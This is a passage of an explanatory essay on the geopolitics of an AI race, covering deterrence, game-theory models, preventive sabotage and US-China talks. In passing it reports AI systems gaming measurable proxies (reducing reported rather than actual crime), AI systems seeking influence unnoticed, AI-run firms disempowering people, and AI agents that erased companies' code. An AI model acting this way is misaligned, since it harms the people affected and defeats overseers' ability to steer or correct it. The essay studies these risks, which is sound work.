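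The defender can also make the task harder, often cheaply, by putting nets over roads, building decoys or keeping its launchers moving. Fearon notes that even if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could keep its own in Lake Superior, out of reach of anti-submarine forces.

This argument has not been tested against a very large income gap. If both sides spend the same share of output, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's income can keep its deterrent only if each countermeasure costs less than a hundredth of what the leader must spend to defeat it. A decoy might cost that little, but a new submarine probably would not. Deterrence also depends on the pace of change, and is safer in a gradual takeoff than in an intelligence explosion. Winter-Levy expects rivals to notice an industrial build-up, such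 as sensors spread across the ocean floor, and to have time to respond. He worries more about AI that suddenly gets better at analysing intelligence a country already collects, because its rivals might not know about it.

Nuclear weapons protect only the countries that have them or have an ally willing to use them. Fearon accepts that AI could help an attacker take land from a country without nuclear weapons, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. A large economic lead would therefore give much more power over most of the world than over China, Russia or the United States.

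### What the United States did in 1945

In 1945 the United States produced perhaps a third to a half of world output, and until 1949 it alone had nuclear weapons. Yet it did not conquer the Soviet Union or stop it from taking control of Eastern Europe. Winter-Levy says American leaders thought the public would not tolerate a nuclear attack, and did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. The United States also lacked the means to win quickly, since it had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948.

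The United States then helped Western Europe and Japan rebuild, and its share of world output fell to about 25% as others caught up. So a country with close to half of world output, the threshold in Davidson's argument, chose to share its growth. The next leader may not do the same, since this is only one case and the United States had a reason to be generous in wanting strong allies against the Soviet Union.

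Weaker countries can also unite. A leader with 40% of world output is outmatched if the other 60% combine against it, but they may not. The political scientist Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states ally against the state that threatens them most, which is not always the strongest. This explains why Western Europe sided with the United States after 1945. A leader that seemed harmless might pass half of world output before anyone organised against it.

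Military superiority also often fails to produce political control. Mateusz cites the American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Iraq fits less well, because the invasion removed the government within weeks and the attempt to shape what followed went badly. An AI leader with millions of robots might find occupation easier than the United States did, but it would still have to decide that the result was worth the killing.

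### Why a slow decline is dangerous

A follower that expects to be much weaker later has a reason to act while it still can. The leader may promise not to exploit its future strength, but it cannot bind itself to keep the promise. In a simple version of the argument, let $w_0$ be the share of disputed matters a follower can secure today, $w_T$ the share it expects later, $s$ the fraction of that decline an attack would prevent, and $k$ the expected cost of the attack. The follower is tempted when

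$$s(w_0 - w_T) > k$$

Suppose a country expects its share to fall from 50% to 20%. A nuclear war that destroyed 90% of everything it had would make no sense, even if the war stopped the whole decline. Sabotage that prevented a third of the decline would save it 10 percentage points, and it might lose less than that in return if nobody could prove it was responsible. The most likely attacks are therefore deniable ones that would lose the attacker little. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, lists options including cyberattacks, sabotage, assassinations and missile strikes, and targets including data centres, power stations, chip factories and researchers.

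A gradual takeoff gives a follower years to plan such an attack, but less reason to launch it in any particular year. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed that bargaining breaks down when power shifts quickly by a large amount. If it shifts slowly, each year's loss is small compared with the losses from a war, and the two sides can keep adjusting their bargain. The danger is probably greatest when a slow decline seems about to become sudden, for example when a rival appears close to AGI or cuts off a vital supply. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, a few months after losing its main source of oil, when its reserves would last roughly two years. American chip controls put China under much less pressure, since it can still make some chips and rent others. Unlike in 1941, both countries also have nuclear weapons.

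Rivals' beliefs about the technology matter more here than its true state. In a RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Sarah Kreps concludes that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far ahead the other side is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem because it leads to carelessness. If Kreps is right, a gradual takeoff could be more dangerous than a fast one, but only if rivals cannot measure each other's progress. They can currently do this fairly well for released models but poorly for unreleased ones.

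According to Mueller, China might have no interest in stopping American progress, because it could let the United States pay for the breakthroughs, steal or copy them, and try to put them to better use. A follower with a good chance of catching up has little reason to risk a war.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that rivals could keep the peace by threatening to disable each other's AI projects, to deter each other from seeking dominance. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favors mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. His approach looks safer, since a government that carried out such a threat against a nuclear power could start the war it was trying to avoid.

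### When is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a game between two identical countries. At the same time, each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into limiting risks. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives $A$, while the other receives $B$. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability $x$, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose $c$, which represents harm from accidents, misuse and war.

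A country's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps to baseline | $(A+B)/2$ | $xA+(1-x)B-c$ |
| Country accelerates | $(1-x)A+xB-c$ | $(A+B)/2-c$ |

Against a cautious rival, accelerating raises a country's expected prize by $(0.5-x)(A-B)$ and costs it $c$. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c$$

Each country then does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither accelerated. If $c$ is larger than the gain, the game becomes a coordination problem with two stable outcomes. Either both countries hold back, with neither wanting to accelerate alone, or both accelerate because each expects the other to.

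For example, let being first be worth 100 and being second 40, and let the slower country win 30% of the time. The gain from accelerating alone is then 12:

| | Cost of 5: prisoner's dilemma | Cost of 20: coordination problem |
|---|---|---|
| Only this country accelerates | 77 | 62 |
| Neither accelerates | 70 | 70 |
| Both accelerate | 65 | 50 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 53 | 38 |

Even with a cost of 20, a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too (50) than by holding back (38). This assumes that the second country to accelerate adds no further danger, an assumption Abraham and colleagues say they might relax. If accelerating second added more than 12 in this example, a country would hold back even if its rival raced.

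They also consider a race of many rounds, in which AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability $p$. Countries can then agree to hold back and threaten to accelerate for good if the other cheats. A cheater gains an edge only until its rival notices. If the countries earn the same in the meantime at either pace, and cheating goes unnoticed for $n$ rounds, the agreement holds when

$$c > (1-p^n)(0.5-x)(A-B)$$

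This condition extends their model, which assumes that a country notices cheating after one round. With a cost of 5 and a 10% chance of AGI each year, the agreement survives if the rival discovers cheating within five years. If the yearly chance is 50%, the agreement fails even if the rival notices after one year. Countries that wait until AGI looks close will find agreement much harder.

The model treats AGI as a single event, so it fits a gradual takeoff poorly. But its main quantity, $A-B$, depends on how long a lead lasts. If the follower catches up six months later with the same technology, $A-B$ is small and the race is hardly worth the danger. But $A-B$ is very large if the hardware-reinvestment loop makes a short lead permanent. Governments that believe leads last will therefore race harder, even if they are wrong.

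Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects frequent AI accidents and suggests that a country that adopts AI later could even gain more in the long run if it handles them better. The scenario is hypothetical, but the early accidents he lists are real, including AI agents that erased companies' code. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that accumulating risks could also create conditions for cooperation.

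### The Rideout strategy

If being second were less frightening, countries would have less reason to race or strike first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand the transition to AGI, whoever leads it. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals produce them. The strategy tries neither to win the race nor to slow it. It is inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, when each side's confidence that its forces would survive an attack reduced the pressure to fire first.

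In RAND's game, this amounts to raising $B$. If being second were worth 80 instead of 40 in the example above, the gain from accelerating alone would fall from 12 to 4. That is less than the cost of 5, so the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination problem.

However, protection is expensive. Mueller points out that a country pays for most defences in advance, and that an attacker can choose whichever laboratories, power lines or people are still vulnerable. The strategy is also better suited to sudden military threats than to slow economic decline. A country could survive every attack and still end up with a tenth of its rival's income, so it would also need its own chips and factories, or a share in the leader's.

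### Rivalry that never ends

If no country or company pulls decisively ahead, each stays under pressure to cut whatever slows it down. Brundage says companies are already cutting corners on safety. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, shows how governments use the rivalry to justify weaker rules, and gives the example of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in the US. Supporters of the ban said that state laws would help China win.

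Paul Christiano described a slower danger in *What failure looks like* (2019). AI is easiest to train on goals that are easy to measure, so a police force using it might reduce reported crimes instead of actual crimes. As such systems take over more decisions, people gradually lose the ability to steer society towards things they care about but cannot measure. He also describes a scenario in which some systems learn to seek influence for its own sake, and people may not notice until they depend on those systems.

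In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines how competition could endanger people even if no system seeks power. In his scenario, companies automate their management one after another because doing so makes them faster and cheaper. They trade mostly with each other, too quickly for people to follow, and eventually use up resources that people need to live. Any company that stopped to let people decide would lose its customers to the others.

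*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to governments and culture. States have had to take some notice of citizens because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI supplies the revenue and security instead, states lose that reason and may ignore their citizens, as some governments with large oil revenues can. Voters could in principle reverse the change, but the companies and officials who benefit from it would have more money and better AI to resist them.

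How quickly this could happen depends on how much faster companies run by AI grow than companies run by people. If AI-run companies start with 10% of the market and grow two percentage points a year faster, they take about 220 years to reach 90%, which leaves plenty of time to change the rules. If they grow 20 points faster, they take 22 years.

### Competition can also protect people

Rivalry also disperses power. Customers can leave a company they distrust, and researchers can take their skills to a competitor. This protection is strongest early in the transition, because leaving helps less once companies no longer need human customers or workers. A government can also impose the same safety rule on every company in its territory, so that none loses business at home by obeying it.

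Regulation may also slow AI development less than its opponents claim. Abiri argues that clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty, though he goes too far when he credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD, which also received large subsidies. Even a rule that delayed every American model by a month would shorten the recent four-to-eight-month lead over China by only an eighth to a quarter.

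No government can impose such rules on both the United States and China, so the two would have to agree to them. They share some interests. Fearon thinks the most serious threat from AGI is that it would help individuals and small groups make biological weapons, which endangers both countries. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons for a similar reason. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that people can keep meaningful control over AI only if rival powers are stable enough to build the institutions for it.

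A single dominant power could end the race between countries without anyone's agreement and take its time over safety. But nobody outside could correct its mistakes or offer its citizens somewhere else to go. Mateusz also warns that control might pass to a small group of officials and AI developers. Dominance might not prevent gradual disempowerment either, because companies inside the country would still compete unless its government stopped them.

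In a gradual takeoff, continued rivalry is more likely than dominance, since few of Sytsma's simulations without an intelligence explosion ended with one power overwhelmingly dominant. Rivalry also leaves more chances to recover from a mistake, provided it does not lead to a nuclear war. That is a reason to prefer several powers that can restrain each other over a single dominant one, but only if they can agree on some limits.

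### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After another summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control".

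The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that the written statements after the talks did not include this.

The United States and China both show signs of taking the shared danger more seriously. In RAND's model, that change turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. But the economic contest continued. That same month, a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad, and China has only paused its newest rare-earth controls. RAND researchers expect that some cooperation would leave both countries better off, but they do not expect it to arise without deliberate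 diplomacy.

Checking compliance will be harder than agreeing on principles. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon, explain that civilian and military AI often look identical, so inspectors would need access to each side's military and commercial secrets. Brundage suggests counting advanced chips and requiring owners to account for what most of them do. That could reveal a large secret training run, but not whether an officer had really considered a target before approving it, so the promise Bessent described would be among the hardest to verify.
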